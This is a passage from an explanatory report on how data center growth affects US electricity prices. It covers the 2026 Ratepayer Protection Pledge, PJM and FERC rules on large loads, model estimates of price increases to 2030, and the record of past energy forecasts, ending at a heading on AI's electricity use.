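On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They promised to build, bring or buy enough new generation for their data centers, pay for all the grid upgrades they need, and pay for power and equipment reserved for them even if they don't use it. They also promised to hire locally and, where possible, to make their backup generators available during shortages.

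The third promise is in substance the same as the minimum payment in a large-load tariff, except that a utility can enforce a tariff. Rivera Rivota and colleagues note that the pledge has no penalties or other way to hold companies to account, and relies on later negotiations with utilities and states.

The pledge also may not protect other customers before new power plants open. A company could pay the full cost of a new gas plant and still raise other customers' prices for several years if its data center opened before the plant did. The pledge doesn't specify how to measure that increase or who would refund it.

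In July, President Trump expanded the pledge to 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities, and predicted that household bills would fall (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*). EPA (2026) claims that the pledge now covers 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. That figure presumably counts all the power that the signers sell or oversee. It doesn't mean that 80% of customers have a legal right to protection. In the version the White House published in July, the governors promise to carry out the pledge's principles only "to the greatest extent possible". Virginia's governor is not among them, and only four of the 13 states in PJM are represented.

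Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for a California consumer group, told Boak and Daly that some of the companies that signed the pledge were opposing a state bill that would force them to keep their promises. Some states have gone further than the pledge. Florida passed a law in May that its governor said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs on to households and small businesses. New York's governor banned construction of large data centers for a year. A US House committee approved a bipartisan bill that would make data centers pay for grid upgrades, but it is not yet law.

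Federal regulators have more power over transmission costs than the pledge does. In June, FERC (2026) began proceedings on how large loads connect to the transmission system and ordered the regional grid operators to defend their rules or propose new ones. According to the law firm White & Case, the orders apply only in the areas those operators run, which exclude most of the Southeast.

### Cutting use at peak hours

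Demand on a grid may be near its peak for only a few dozen hours a year. A data center that uses less grid power in those hours can, at least in principle, connect without requiring new power plants. It could delay work that isn't urgent, move it to another site, or run on batteries or backup generators.

Norris, Profeta and colleagues at Duke University (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, estimated how much new demand the existing US system could take on in this way. They used hourly records from 22 grid areas that cover about 95% of US peak demand. They added a constant new load to each area and assumed it would cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed the area's previous seasonal peak.

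| Energy the new load gives up in a year | New load the grid could serve, GW | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 85 | 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 177 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 126 | 366 | 2.5 |

Even the smallest of these loads is more than three times the average combined draw of all US data centers in 2024. The new load would also keep at least half of its power in nearly 90% of the hours when it is cut.

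The Duke estimate is best read as an upper limit. It leaves out transmission constraints, so some of the spare capacity may be far from where companies want to build. Peak hours determine how many plants a grid needs, but the new load would use energy all year. A constant 76 GW would consume about 660 TWh, or roughly 16% of current US demand. If existing gas plants supplied all of it, they would burn about 12 billion cubic feet more gas a day, nearly three times the LNG capacity that exporters plan to add each year. Flexible data centers could therefore raise electricity prices by raising the price of gas, even if they avoided a shortage of plants.

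*Flexible Data Centers and the Grid* (Knittel, Senga and Wang, 2025) models the power systems of the Mid-Atlantic, Texas and the West, including fuel and investment costs. In all three regions, flexible data centers lowered total system costs by moving demand away from peak hours. Emissions fell where the shifted demand used more wind and solar power, but could rise where it made coal and gas plants run more.

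Lower costs for the system don't necessarily reach households. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the data centers cut their use at the peak from 150 MW to 50 MW. If the utility has already built its plants and lines, it still has to collect the same $200 million for them. Under the second rule, data centers now pay $19 million less, and the average household pays about $4.60 a month more. Martin and Peskoe warn about this. The cut helps everyone only if it lets the utility avoid building something, so it is worth far more on a growing system than on one with plenty of spare capacity.

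Getting connected sooner gives data center companies an even stronger reason to be flexible. At PJM's latest capacity price, a 100 MW site that needed no capacity at the peak would save about $11 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of its chips. But Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite research suggesting that sites could reach full operation three to five years earlier by accepting occasional cuts and bringing their own capacity. For the Stargate campus in Texas, giving up 0.25% of a year's computing would waste about $20 million of equipment costs, roughly as much as a one-day delay.

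Not every quick reduction in demand is useful. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that one AI training load fell from 450 MW to 7 MW in 36 seconds. A grid operator that isn't expecting such a drop has to cut generation just as fast to keep the system stable.

### When many data centers chase cheap power

The Knittel model schedules data centers in whatever way is best for the whole system, but real companies would be more likely to minimize their own bills. *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap* (Pan, Alexakis and Konstantinou, 2026) simulates what would happen if they did, using 11 data center sites in Texas with their projected 2030 capacity. In the simulation, companies can delay computing jobs, move them between their own sites, and change how many computers work on each job.

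Shifting their electricity use to get lower prices cut the six companies' electricity spending by 7–21% in summer and 11–29% in winter, but it concentrated their demand in the same hours. Their combined peak summer demand rose from 7.2 GW to 9.2 GW, and the largest change in one site's demand within an hour rose from about 0.2 GW to 1.6 GW.

The effect on the grid depended on what kind of flexibility they had. These results are for summer, compared with companies that ignored prices.

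| What companies could change | Electricity spending | Hours of congestion on transmission lines |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly when jobs run | −10.4% | −33.5% |
| Where jobs run | −13.3% | −15.5% |
| Both | −17.6% | +0.1% |

Either kind of flexibility relieved congestion when companies used it alone. When companies used both, they saved the most money, but the grid no longer benefited because they relieved some lines and overloaded others.

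The Texas simulation keeps prices fixed, so it can't show what happens to the cheap hours. A separate national analysis by Pan and colleagues lets prices respond. As computing moved to places and times where power was cheap, the added demand raised prices there and left fewer very cheap hours. Prices elsewhere could fall as demand moved away, so the effect on a household that pays an average rate is unclear. But if data centers narrow the gap between cheap and expensive hours, fewer investors will build batteries, which Texas relies on heavily during its evening peaks.

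The simulation covers only two sample weeks and assumes companies can move work more freely than is probably realistic. The basic problem is still plausible, because customers who all respond to the same price will tend to shift their electricity use together. A grid operator can avoid this by telling specific sites when to cut back instead of relying on prices alone.

### On-site generation

A data center that builds its own gas plant can avoid the wait for a grid connection, but at recent turbine prices its power costs about 10.7 cents per kWh, while the average industrial customer paid 9.64 cents in August 2026. Steady use would lower the cost of on-site power, and spare turbines for breakdowns would raise it. For a 100 MW site, each extra cent per kWh adds about $9 million a year, much less than a delay would cost.

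When a data center supplies its own power, other customers don't have to pay for plants or lines to serve it, but it also doesn't help them pay for the existing grid. On-site plants still compete with utilities for turbines and gas. If companies ran 10 GW of data centers on small gas turbines, they would burn about 2 billion cubic feet of gas a day, roughly half the LNG capacity that exporters plan to add in a year.

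A data center can instead locate next to an existing power plant and buy its output directly. This is quick, but it adds no supply. If a 1,000 MW nuclear plant stops selling to the grid, the grid operator has to replace its output with more expensive power, just as if demand had grown by 1,000 MW. Martin and Peskoe count such deals as a third way of shifting costs to the public.

In December 2025, FERC found PJM's rules for data centers located beside power plants unreasonable and ordered it to offer a choice of services, according to Mondaq. Under ordinary service, a 500 MW data center with a 400 MW plant beside it pays as if it drew all 500 MW from the grid. Under a firm contract for 100 MW, PJM plans and buys capacity only for that amount, and the data center pays a penalty if it draws more when its own plant fails. The data center can also take interruptible service, either permanently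 or until PJM finishes the grid upgrades needed to serve it. The firm contract is a reasonable compromise, as long as the penalty is high enough to stop companies from treating the grid as free backup.

### PJM's curtailment rules

Most data centers in PJM have no power plant beside them. The market monitor asked FERC to make PJM connect large loads only when it had enough lines and generation to serve them. FERC rejected the complaint in 2026 because the monitor had not met its legal burden, but acknowledged that the complaint raised "very important issues", according to a summary from NYSRC (2026).

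PJM's own plan was to connect data centers quickly and cut them off first in a shortage. Its board outlined this in January 2026 and proposed detailed rules in July. Under the rules described in Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026), a new data center without its own power supply could still have connected if it agreed to lose power before other customers. One that brought new supply would have avoided those cuts. If the rules had worked, a data center that connected before its power plant was ready would have borne most of the risk itself.

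On October 9, FERC rejected most of the plan, saying that the rules intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). States regulate sales to final customers, and deciding which customers lose power first is close to that role. The decision leaves curtailment largely to the states (SEJ, 2026, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*), and PJM covers 13 of them. A state that imposes strict rules on its own may lose data centers to a neighbor while still sharing the cost of the region's capacity.

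In November, PJM proposed studying new data centers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That could help match new demand with new supply, but a faster review won't shorten the wait for a gas turbine.

Texas has avoided the dispute over authority because its main grid lies within the state and is mostly outside FERC's control. Under a 2025 law, new customers of 75 MW or more must be able to cut their use when the grid operator orders it in an emergency. The law protects households from some blackouts, but it has less effect on prices because wholesale power is usually very expensive before an emergency begins.

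## Computer models of prices to 2030

Researchers also use computer models to simulate the future power system with and without the extra demand from data centers. Their estimates of the price increase between 2027 and 2030 range from less than 1% to 79%. The models differ in how much demand they add, which price they measure and, above all, whether they allow new plants to be built in response.

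### What each type of model holds fixed

A dispatch model takes a given set of power plants and finds the cheapest way to run them. For each hour, it minimizes the total running cost

Σ *c*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ

where *c*ᵢ is plant *i*'s running cost per MWh and *q*ᵢ is its output. The outputs have to add up to demand, and no plant can exceed its available capacity. The price is the cost of supplying one more MWh.

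A capacity expansion model also determines what to build. It minimizes running costs plus the yearly cost of new plants and, in some versions, new transmission lines. An economy-wide model adds other industries, households and foreign trade, so it can simulate factories cutting production when power gets more expensive. Economy-wide models usually have less detail about the power system, and can miss the few hours when electricity is very scarce.

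The price forecast depends heavily on the choice of model. For the hypothetical region described earlier, a dispatch model would give $60 per MWh, the price customers pay before new plants open, while a capacity expansion model would give $45, the price they pay once builders have built enough plants to meet demand.

### The Dallas Fed's dispatch model

Kay and colleagues, two of whom work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, modeled 3,368 coal, gas and oil units across the contiguous United States. They calculated each unit's running cost from its fuel use, fuel price, maintenance and pollution permits. They took the output of wind, solar, nuclear and hydroelectric plants as given.

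To estimate the effect of existing data centers, they removed data centers' demand from each hour between 2021 and September 2025 and ran the model again. They found that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 2–6% on average. By late 2025, the increase was $0.50 to $2.00 per MWh (0.05 to 0.2 cents per kWh). It was about $5 per MWh in the region that includes Virginia and the Carolinas, but less than $1 in Texas, probably because developers there had built so many new plants.

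The central estimate is that data centers added $34.4 billion to the wholesale cost of fossil power over the whole period, with $21.8 billion going to fuel and other running costs and $12.6 billion to extra income for plant owners. Only $5.6 billion of that extra income arose in restructured markets. Elsewhere, regulators base rates on costs, so customers wouldn't normally pay the rest of the extra income.

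For 2026 to 2028, the model adds the plants that developers have announced and removes those due to close. It doesn't add more plants in response to high prices. Kay and colleagues think this is reasonable over three years, since new plants often wait more than five years for a grid connection. They tested four demand scenarios.

| Scenario | Planned data center capacity that opens | How data centers run | Increase in generation costs by 2028 |
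|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100% | At full power all the time | About 60% |
| Mid-range, peak | 60% | At typical utilization, during business hours | 20–30% |
| Mid-range, even | 60% | At typical utilization, all day | 20–30% |
| Low | 60% | At half the mid-range level | 10–15% |

Wholesale prices rise by about 50% in the high scenario and 20% in the more moderate ones. These increases are relative to a country with no data centers, so they include the effect of data centers already running. Kay and colleagues call the high scenario highly improbable. In many of its hours, the model has too few power plants to meet demand, so the 50% is better read as a sign of shortages than as a price forecast.

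To estimate the effect on retail prices, they assume that utilities pass on the full increase within a year and that energy makes up half the retail price. A 20% wholesale increase then raises retail prices by 10%, and a 50% increase raises them by 25%. These estimates are probably too high, since wholesale power makes up only about a third of the average retail price. At the 2025 wholesale price of $47 per MWh, a 20% increase adds 0.9 cents per kWh, or about 5% of the average household price, and a 50% increase adds 2.4 cents, or about 14%. A household that uses 1,000 kWh a month would pay $9 or $24 more per month.

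The model understates prices in some ways and overstates them in others. Its average price for the organized wholesale markets from 2021 to 2025 was $39.99 per MWh, compared with an actual average of $45.43. Most of the gap disappeared when Kay and colleagues dropped the most extreme hours, so the model probably misses price spikes. It also leaves out capacity payments, which have already become expensive in PJM. But it assumes that each region supplies its own data centers, which overstates the price increase in regions that could import more power. When Kay and colleagues let neighboring regions share their plants freely, the increase around Virginia shrank substantially.

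They also reran the forecast with no new wind farms and a half or a quarter of the planned solar. Generation costs rose considerably more in every demand scenario. So even in a dispatch model, the forecast depends heavily on how much is built, which the researchers have to choose themselves.

### Texas with new plants and lines

In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a capacity expansion model to study Texas. They added 371 announced data center projects, which total 38.9 GW by 2030, including about 8 GW already in operation. The model could build gas plants, solar and wind farms, batteries and transmission lines. It covered May to October in three-hour steps, using the weather of each year from 2019 to 2023.

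With 2023 weather, the average wholesale price rises from $26.43 to $37.67 per MWh, adding 1.12 cents per kWh to household costs. Zhou and colleagues then used a more detailed artificial version of the Texas grid to find which lines would overload if another line failed. Reinforcing them would cost $32.4 billion, or $2.7 billion a year at 8% interest over 40 years. Texas divides such costs according to customers' demand at four summer peaks. For a household whose demand at those peaks is twice its average, the reinforcements would add 0.52 cents per kWh.

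The total increase is 1.64 cents per kWh, 68% of it from wholesale prices. A household that uses 1,000 kWh a month would pay about $16 more a month, though a fixed-price contract could delay the increase. If developers can build gas plants beside the data centers, the increase falls to 0.92 cents, mostly because wholesale prices rise less.

| Assumption changed | Household increase, cents per kWh |
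|---|---|
| None (main result) | 1.64 |
| Gas plants allowed beside data centers | 0.92 |
| Weather year, 2019–2023 | 1.28–2.26 |
| Gas price halved | 1.11 |
| Gas price 50% higher | 1.56 |
| Household peak demand 1.8–2.5 times its average | 1.59–1.77 |
| Value placed on avoiding a shortage | 1.42–2.08 |
| Data centers left out when dividing transmission costs | 1.87 |

Strangely, the household increase is smaller than in the main result whether gas becomes cheaper or more expensive. This probably has more to do with the price cap than with gas. New plants in the model earn much of their income in a few hours of extreme prices, but Zhou and colleagues cap all prices at $5,000 per MWh, the Texas market's limit. The share of income above the cap varies from case to case. Without the cap, the wholesale increase with 2023 weather stays between 2.4 and 2.7 cents per kWh.

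The main result therefore leaves out some of the revenue owners would need to justify building the plants. Texas also pays generators through a reserve-pricing system. When Zhou and colleagues included it, the wholesale part of the increase fell to 0.81 cents with 2023 weather but rose to 2.34–2.89 cents with the weather of the other four years. Adding the transmission charge brings the household increase in those years to roughly 3 cents, almost twice the main result.

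Other assumptions push the estimate up. Zhou and colleagues assume that every announced project opens, draws about 90% of its full power and takes all of it from the grid. Those projects would use about 307 TWh a year, more than all US data centers used in 2024. By contrast, *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026) uses a medium forecast from EPRI in which data centers add 49 GW to peak demand nationwide between 2024 and 2030. Its regional figures imply that only about 7 GW of this would be in Texas. Zhou and colleagues also count the full yearly cost of new plants in the six months they simulate, so the increase averaged over a whole year could be considerably smaller.

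However, the price does not fall in proportion if fewer data centers open.

| Share of the 38.9 GW that is built | Wholesale part of the increase, cents per kWh |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 75% | 0.76 |
| 100% | 1.12 |

A quarter of the demand still causes 60% of the wholesale price increase. This is probably because the Texas wholesale price starts well below the cost of a new plant, so it has to rise towards that cost as soon as the state needs any new plants. Assuming that every project opens therefore exaggerates the increase less than one might expect.

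### National and economy-wide models

*Electricity Grid Impacts of Rising Demand from Data Centers* (Wade, Blackhurst and colleagues, 2025) uses a national capacity expansion model. It finds that growth in data centers and cryptocurrency mining would raise wholesale costs by an average of 8% by 2030, and by more than 25% in central and northern Virginia. More than 25 GW of old coal plants would stay open, largely to supply data centers. These results assume the federal clean energy subsidies in force at the time, some of which Congress has since cut back.

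The NC State team's 2026 update, *Data Centers Are Driving Up Power Bills*, reports a wider range, with national increases of 6–29% across the scenarios and increases of up to 57% in some regions. Restoring the subsidies would reduce the increase. Spreading data centers more evenly would lower the regional peaks but have little effect on the national average. The 57% is therefore mostly a result of where companies build, and is a poor guide to what a typical American household would pay.

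The International Monetary Fund's economy-wide model covers 25 regions and 36 industries. Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Power Hungry*, used it to simulate a boom in computing that raises US data centers' electricity use from 178 TWh in 2024 to 606 TWh in 2030. They then placed two limits on new supply: solar and wind could grow no faster than their average rate over the previous five years, and investment in power lines could not exceed its level without the boom.

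| Region | Price increase by 2030 without the limits | With both limits |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| Europe | 0.45% | 3.6% |
| China | 0.35% | 5.3% |

The limit on power lines matters more. Without new lines, data centers have to take electricity from other users, and growth in energy-intensive US manufacturing slows by 0.3 percentage points a year.

The 0.9% price increase looks too low. US electricity supply grows by 8% in that scenario, which implies a supply elasticity of about 9, more than three times the long-run estimate for renewables mentioned earlier. Bogmans and colleagues also note that the model leaves out other sources of price pressure, such as electric cars. Prices could also rise by more than 8.6%, because the limits behind that figure still allow solar, wind and the grid to expand.

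### Official US scenarios

A short-term EIA scenario assumes that electricity demand grows 50% faster than expected in both 2026 and 2027. According to Utility Dive, the average wholesale price in northern Texas in 2027 would then be 78.9% higher than the $47.39 per MWh in EIA's main forecast. Prices in most other regions would be 4–5% higher. PJM's would rise about 4%, partly because PJM can import power from its neighbors.

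Texas has few connections to other grids. About 66 more hours at the $5,000 price limit would be enough to raise the yearly average by 78.9%, or about $37 per MWh. A forecast that depends on so few hours is very sensitive to the weather and to how many batteries are available. The 4% figure for PJM leaves out capacity payments, so it may make the risk of higher costs look smaller than it is.

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* uses a model of the whole energy system to look further ahead. American Public Power Association (2026) reports that electricity use grows 0.9% to 1.6% a year to 2050 across the outlook's cases, slower than the 1.7% a year from 2020 to 2025. EIA describes these cases as what could happen under certain assumptions, not as predictions. The main case, which EIA now calls a "Counterfactual Baseline", includes 2024 limits on power plants' carbon emissions, according to Synapse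 Energy Economics' *AEO 2026 shows the growing importance of electricity affordability across the economy* (2026).

### The results side by side

The last column converts each result to cents per kWh, assuming customers pay the full increase. It uses the 2025 US wholesale price of $47 per MWh, except for the EIA scenario in Texas, which has its own starting price. The IMF percentages apply to the average retail price of 13.63 cents.

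| Study | Region | Year | Price measured | New supply | Increase | Cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues, moderate | US | 2028 | Wholesale | Announced plants only | 20% | 0.9 |
| Kay and colleagues, high | US | 2028 | Wholesale | Announced plants only | 50% | 2.4 |
| EIA's *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026) | Northern Texas | 2027 | Wholesale | Little time to build more | 79% | 3.7 |
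| Same scenario | PJM | 2027 | Wholesale | Little time to build more | 4% | 0.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Texas | 2030 | Household, May–October | Plants and lines, with gas at existing sites | – | 1.6 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Texas | 2030 | Household, May–October | Same, plus gas beside data centers | – | 0.9 |
| Wade and colleagues | US | 2030 | Wholesale | Cheapest mix, with 2025 subsidies | 8% | 0.4 |
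| NC State | US | 2030 | Wholesale | Cheapest mix, several scenarios | 6–29% | 0.3–1.4 |
| Bogmans and colleagues | US | 2030 | Average electricity price | Responds freely | 0.9% | 0.1 |
| Bogmans and colleagues | US | 2030 | Average electricity price | Limited renewables and lines | 8.6% | 1.2 |

The studies also use different baselines. Kay and colleagues compare their results with a scenario in which the country has no data centers, Wade and colleagues with one in which data centers stop growing, and EIA with a forecast that already includes fast data center growth. EIA's price increases are therefore in addition to whatever the expected data centers add.

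Most national results are between 0.1 and 1.4 cents per kWh, or roughly 1–8% of the average household price. The larger figures come from Texas or from the improbable scenario in which every planned data center in the country opens and runs at full power.

### How much depends on new supply

To isolate the effect of new supply, Johnson and colleagues ran one model of 16 US regions twice, adding the same 10 to 150 GW of constant demand each time. They first kept all power plants and batteries at their 2024 levels, then let the model build more. With 50 GW of new demand, the wholesale energy price was only beginning to differ between the two runs. Without new plants, it was 4% higher at 75 GW and 28% higher at 150 GW. The price stayed fairly stable when the model could build more, so nearly all of the increase in this model comes from the lack of new supply.

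The difference would probably appear sooner in practice, because data centers in the run without new plants have to cut their use whenever the grid is short of power. Even with 50 GW of new demand, 14 of the 16 regions have to cut more than 90% of their new demand in at least one hour. The model also puts data centers where the grid has the most room. When Johnson and colleagues used the locations companies have announced instead, the price in the region that includes Virginia was about 7% higher.

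Modeled prices for Texas are not meaningful without new construction. Zhou and colleagues found that the existing system would leave unmet demand equal to 9.5–13.4% of the demand it could serve, and that prices would exceed the $5,000 limit somewhere on the grid at all times. Adding plants and batteries eliminates nearly all of the shortage but costs $16.7 billion a year. Allowing new transmission lines as well lowers the cost to $4.5 billion a year.

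Different assumptions about new supply explain the whole gap between the IMF's 0.9% and 8.6%, and probably much of the gap between Kay and colleagues' 20% and Wade and colleagues' 8%. They do not explain why Kay and colleagues get 20% in one scenario and 50% in another, because both scenarios have the same plants. Demand forecasts for the same year also vary widely. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) projects that data centers will use the equivalent of 10% of US generation in 2030 in one case and 14% in another.

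Even models that allow new plants disagree. The wholesale price barely changes in Johnson and colleagues' national model, but rises 43% in Zhou and colleagues' Texas model. Texas adds far more demand for its size, but the two prices also include different costs. In the Texas model, power prices have to cover much of the cost of new plants. Johnson and colleagues report only the cost of producing energy, so customers would pay for the plants separately, through capacity payments or regulated rates.

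That separate cost can be large. Johnson and colleagues find that building new plants lowers the energy price but raises the total cost of the power system, because the plants cost more than the fuel they save. The comparison leaves out what data centers would spend on backup power or lose by shutting down, so it doesn't show that building is a mistake. But unless data centers pay for the new plants, bills could rise even if wholesale energy prices stay stable.

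## How electricity prices are forecast and how accurate past forecasts were

Simulated prices for 2030 can be no more accurate than the forecasts of demand, fuel prices and construction used to produce them. Forecasters have published such forecasts for more than fifty years, long enough to measure their typical error. Both the size of the error and the method used depend a lot on how far ahead they were forecasting.

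### Days, years and decades

Traders and utilities forecast tomorrow's wholesale prices with statistics. A simple model treats each hour of the day separately:

*p*(tomorrow) = *a* + *b* × *p*(today) + *c* × *p*(a week ago) + *d* × expected demand

A regression on past data gives the coefficients *a* to *d*. The price from a week ago accounts for the difference between weekdays and weekends, and many models add gas prices and forecasts of wind and sunshine. Neural networks are better at fitting the sudden jump in price when generating capacity runs short, but well-built regressions are often nearly as accurate.

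These models work because day-ahead weather forecasts are good and tomorrow's power plants and customers will be almost the same as today's. Suppose a heat wave pushes the price $20 above normal, and 70% of any gap usually carries over to the next day. The model predicts a price $14 above normal tomorrow, but only 14 cents above normal in two weeks. After that, it predicts the average of its past data, which can't show how many data centers Virginia will have in 2030.

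Someone forecasting electricity prices for 2030 can ignore most of the weather, because it averages out over a year. The price of gas, the number of new power plants and the law matter much more, and a day-ahead model takes these as given. A good record of forecasting tomorrow's prices is therefore little evidence of skill at forecasting the next decade's. Long-range forecasters also get far less practice, because they may see only three or four separate decades play out in a career, while a day-ahead forecaster can check 365 results a year.

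To forecast prices for the next year or two, EIA combines statistics with a simplified model of supply and demand. In a 2026 edition of its short-term outlook, EIA expected the average household price to rise from 17.2 cents per kWh in 2025 to 18.2 cents in 2026 and 18.7 cents in 2027.

Forecasts for decades ahead usually come as scenarios. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) has a baseline and ten alternatives that vary economic growth, technology costs, policy and the supply of oil and gas. Across these cases, the price of gas ranges from below $3 to above $10 per million British thermal units (Btu), and electricity prices move closely with it. The agency assigns them no probabilities and warns against treating even the baseline as the most likely.

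### Forward prices and the payment for risk

A forward price is agreed today for power delivered later. It is appealing as a forecast because the traders who set it lose money if they are badly wrong. It also reflects what they know about new data centers, plant closures and gas supplies. Trading is heaviest for delivery in the next few years, so forward prices provide little information about the mid-2030s.

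However, a forward price also includes a payment for risk. Suppose the wholesale price next August has a 90% chance of averaging $40 per MWh and a 10% chance of averaging $200. The expected price is $56. A retailer that has promised its customers a fixed rate could go bankrupt at $200, so it may be willing to pay $60 now to avoid the risk. Anyone who reads the $60 as a forecast will overestimate the expected price by about 7%.

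Bessembinder and Lemmon (2002), in *Equilibrium Pricing and Optimal Hedging in Electricity Forward Markets*, worked out how large this payment should be when generators and retailers both want to avoid risk:

forward price = expected price + *α* × variance + *γ* × skewness

Variance measures how much the price moves, and skewness measures how lopsided the movements are. In their model, *γ* is normally positive because occasional extreme spikes make retailers keen to buy in advance. *α* is normally negative because, when prices vary without large spikes, generators have more to gain from fixing a price than retailers do, and the forward price can fall below the expected one. Their early evidence from US markets fitted the model, with the largest premiums in summer.

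The payment for risk should matter most in Texas. In late 2025, EIA expected wholesale prices in northern Texas to rise 45% in 2026, and Electrical Contractor reports that the agency attributed the increase to large hourly price spikes in summer. This rise was the main reason EIA expected the national average to go from $47 to $51 per MWh. These forecasts come from a model, so they include no payment for risk. A Texas forward price for the same summer could be well above EIA's forecast even if traders expected the same weather and demand.

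PJM's auctions have already set the price of capacity through May 2029. This removes one source of uncertainty from customers' bills, although the price of energy can still change.

Even a perfect forecast of wholesale energy costs would cover only about a third of the average retail price. There is no forward market for other costs, such as Virginia's substations or California's wildfire insurance. Forward power prices also already include the expected effect of data centers, so they can't show what power would have cost without data centers.

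### How accurate EIA's projections have been

Every few years, EIA compares its past long-term projections with actual outcomes. The figures below come from its *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), which covers projections published since 1994 and outcomes through 2021. The last three columns give the standard deviation of the errors for projections one, five and ten years ahead. Price errors are measured in logarithms, so 0.119 means a typical miss of about 12%, and 0.530 a typical miss by a factor of 1.7.

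| Quantity | Average error | Projections that were too high | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity price, real | 9.8% | 32% | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.136 |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 71% | 0.016 | 0.046 | 0.086 |
| Coal price for power plants, real | 20.5% | 42% | 0.066 | 0.241 | 0.343 |
| Gas price for power plants, real | 46.9% | 58% | 0.215 | 0.530 | 0.660 |

EIA's electricity price forecasts came within about 10% even though its gas price forecasts were far off. One reason is that much of the retail price pays for plants and lines that already exist, so it can't move very far in five years. Errors also offset each other. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) explains that gas and renewables were cheaper than expected, which made up for increases in capital and compliance costs. Future forecasts could miss by more than 9.8%, because the errors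 could all push in the same direction next time.

EIA's 2010 gas projection shows how large a single error can be. EIA expected gas at Henry Hub, the Louisiana pipeline junction whose price is the US benchmark, to cost about $7 per million Btu in 2025, measured in 2008 dollars. That is roughly $10 in 2025 dollars, but the actual price was about $3.50. An efficient gas plant burns around 7 million Btu per MWh, so its fuel would have cost about $70 per MWh at the projected price, compared with about $25 at the actual price. Shale drilling was already well under way in 2010, but drillers kept getting better at it. In some years, gas production exceeded even EIA's scenario with unusually abundant supplies.

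Some errors arise because EIA designs its projections to assume that current laws will stay in place and that tax credits will expire on schedule. Congress repeatedly extended the credits for wind and solar, which helped make EIA's projections of solar generation usually too low, with an average error of 46%. A forecaster who expects Congress to change the law again has good reason to depart from EIA's baseline.

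The direction of EIA's errors in projecting electricity prices depends on the period. In the review published in 2022, about two-thirds of its price projections were too low. The 2026 review, which covers editions since 2005, finds that prices were generally close to the projections or slightly below them. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) tested correcting forecasts for past bias on 18 quantities that EIA projects, from oil prices to electricity sales, and found that the correction made forecasts worse for most of them.

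Kaack and colleagues also compared EIA's projections with the simplest forecast, that nothing will change. Across the 2003 to 2014 editions, the no-change forecast was more accurate for 10 of the 18 quantities. They note that the period favored this forecast because several long trends, including growth in electricity sales, had just ended. It would have done badly in the 1960s and might do badly now.

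The latest revision suggests that forecast errors are growing again. According to Synapse Energy Economics, EIA's 2026 outlook forecasts a household price of $0.17 per kWh for 2026, 12% higher than the 2025 outlook's forecast for the same year. This revision is nearly twice EIA's typical error in forecasting the average price over such a short horizon, though household prices may be somewhat harder to predict than the average.

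### The demand that never came

Forecasts of demand have a worse reputation than forecasts of price, mainly because of those made in the 1970s. In *What Can History Teach Us?* (2002), Craig, Gadgil and Koomey reviewed forecasts of US energy use in 2000 that were at least two decades old. Most were far too high, and actual use was at the very bottom of the range of forecasts. The forecasters hadn't foreseen how much energy the economy would save after the oil shocks. Their uncertainty ranges were also much too narrow, which was arguably the more serious mistake, because a utility that knows a forecast is uncertain can build in stages.

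Nelson and Peck (1985) studied the ten-year demand forecasts that the North American Electric Reliability Council compiled from utilities. In 1974, utilities expected demand to grow by more than 7% a year. They cut the forecast almost every year, to around 3% by the early 1980s, and actual demand was below the successive forecasts. Growth of 7% a year would have doubled demand in a decade, but between 1974 and 1984 it grew by close to 3% a year, or about a third in total. A utility that had built everything the first forecast called for would have ended up with almost 50% more capacity than it needed.

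Each forecast in the fan was a reasonable response to the one before if the latest slowdown was temporary, which was easy to believe after decades of 7% growth. Customers were also reacting to rising prices, and that response takes years to build up. Forecasters can make the same mistake in a boom by treating its first years as temporary.

### Half the grid for the internet

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet already used 8% of US electricity. They thought it reasonable to project that half the grid would be powering the digital economy within a decade. They multiplied the number of devices by the power each one drew, which is a sound method, but they used power figures that were too high, such as about 1,000 watts for a typical personal computer and its accessories.

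Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory redid the calculation using measurements instead of assumptions. A computer and monitor of the time drew closer to 150 watts. They concluded that the total was about eight times too high, so the internet was using roughly 1% of US electricity. The laboratory later estimated that all office, telephone and network equipment, including the power used to manufacture it, accounted for about 3% of US electricity.

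The forecast was no more accurate than the starting figure. Total US electricity sales grew by less than 10% between 1999 and 2009, and data centers used about 2% of the total in 2010. In 2007, the Environmental Protection Agency also overestimated demand, though by less. It told Congress that data centers were on course to use more than 100 TWh by 2011, but they used about 70 TWh.

This history is a good reason to check how figures for AI's electricity use were produced, but a weaker reason to expect that use to fall short of forecasts. Huber and Mills were wrong about how much power the internet was using at the time, an error that measurements could have revealed. Current estimates for data centers rest on much better data about the machines in operation, and utilities meter the largest sites. Berkeley estimates that US data centers used 76 TWh in 2018 and 192 TWh in 2024, so demand has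 already been growing quickly for several years.

### Forecasts of AI's electricity use

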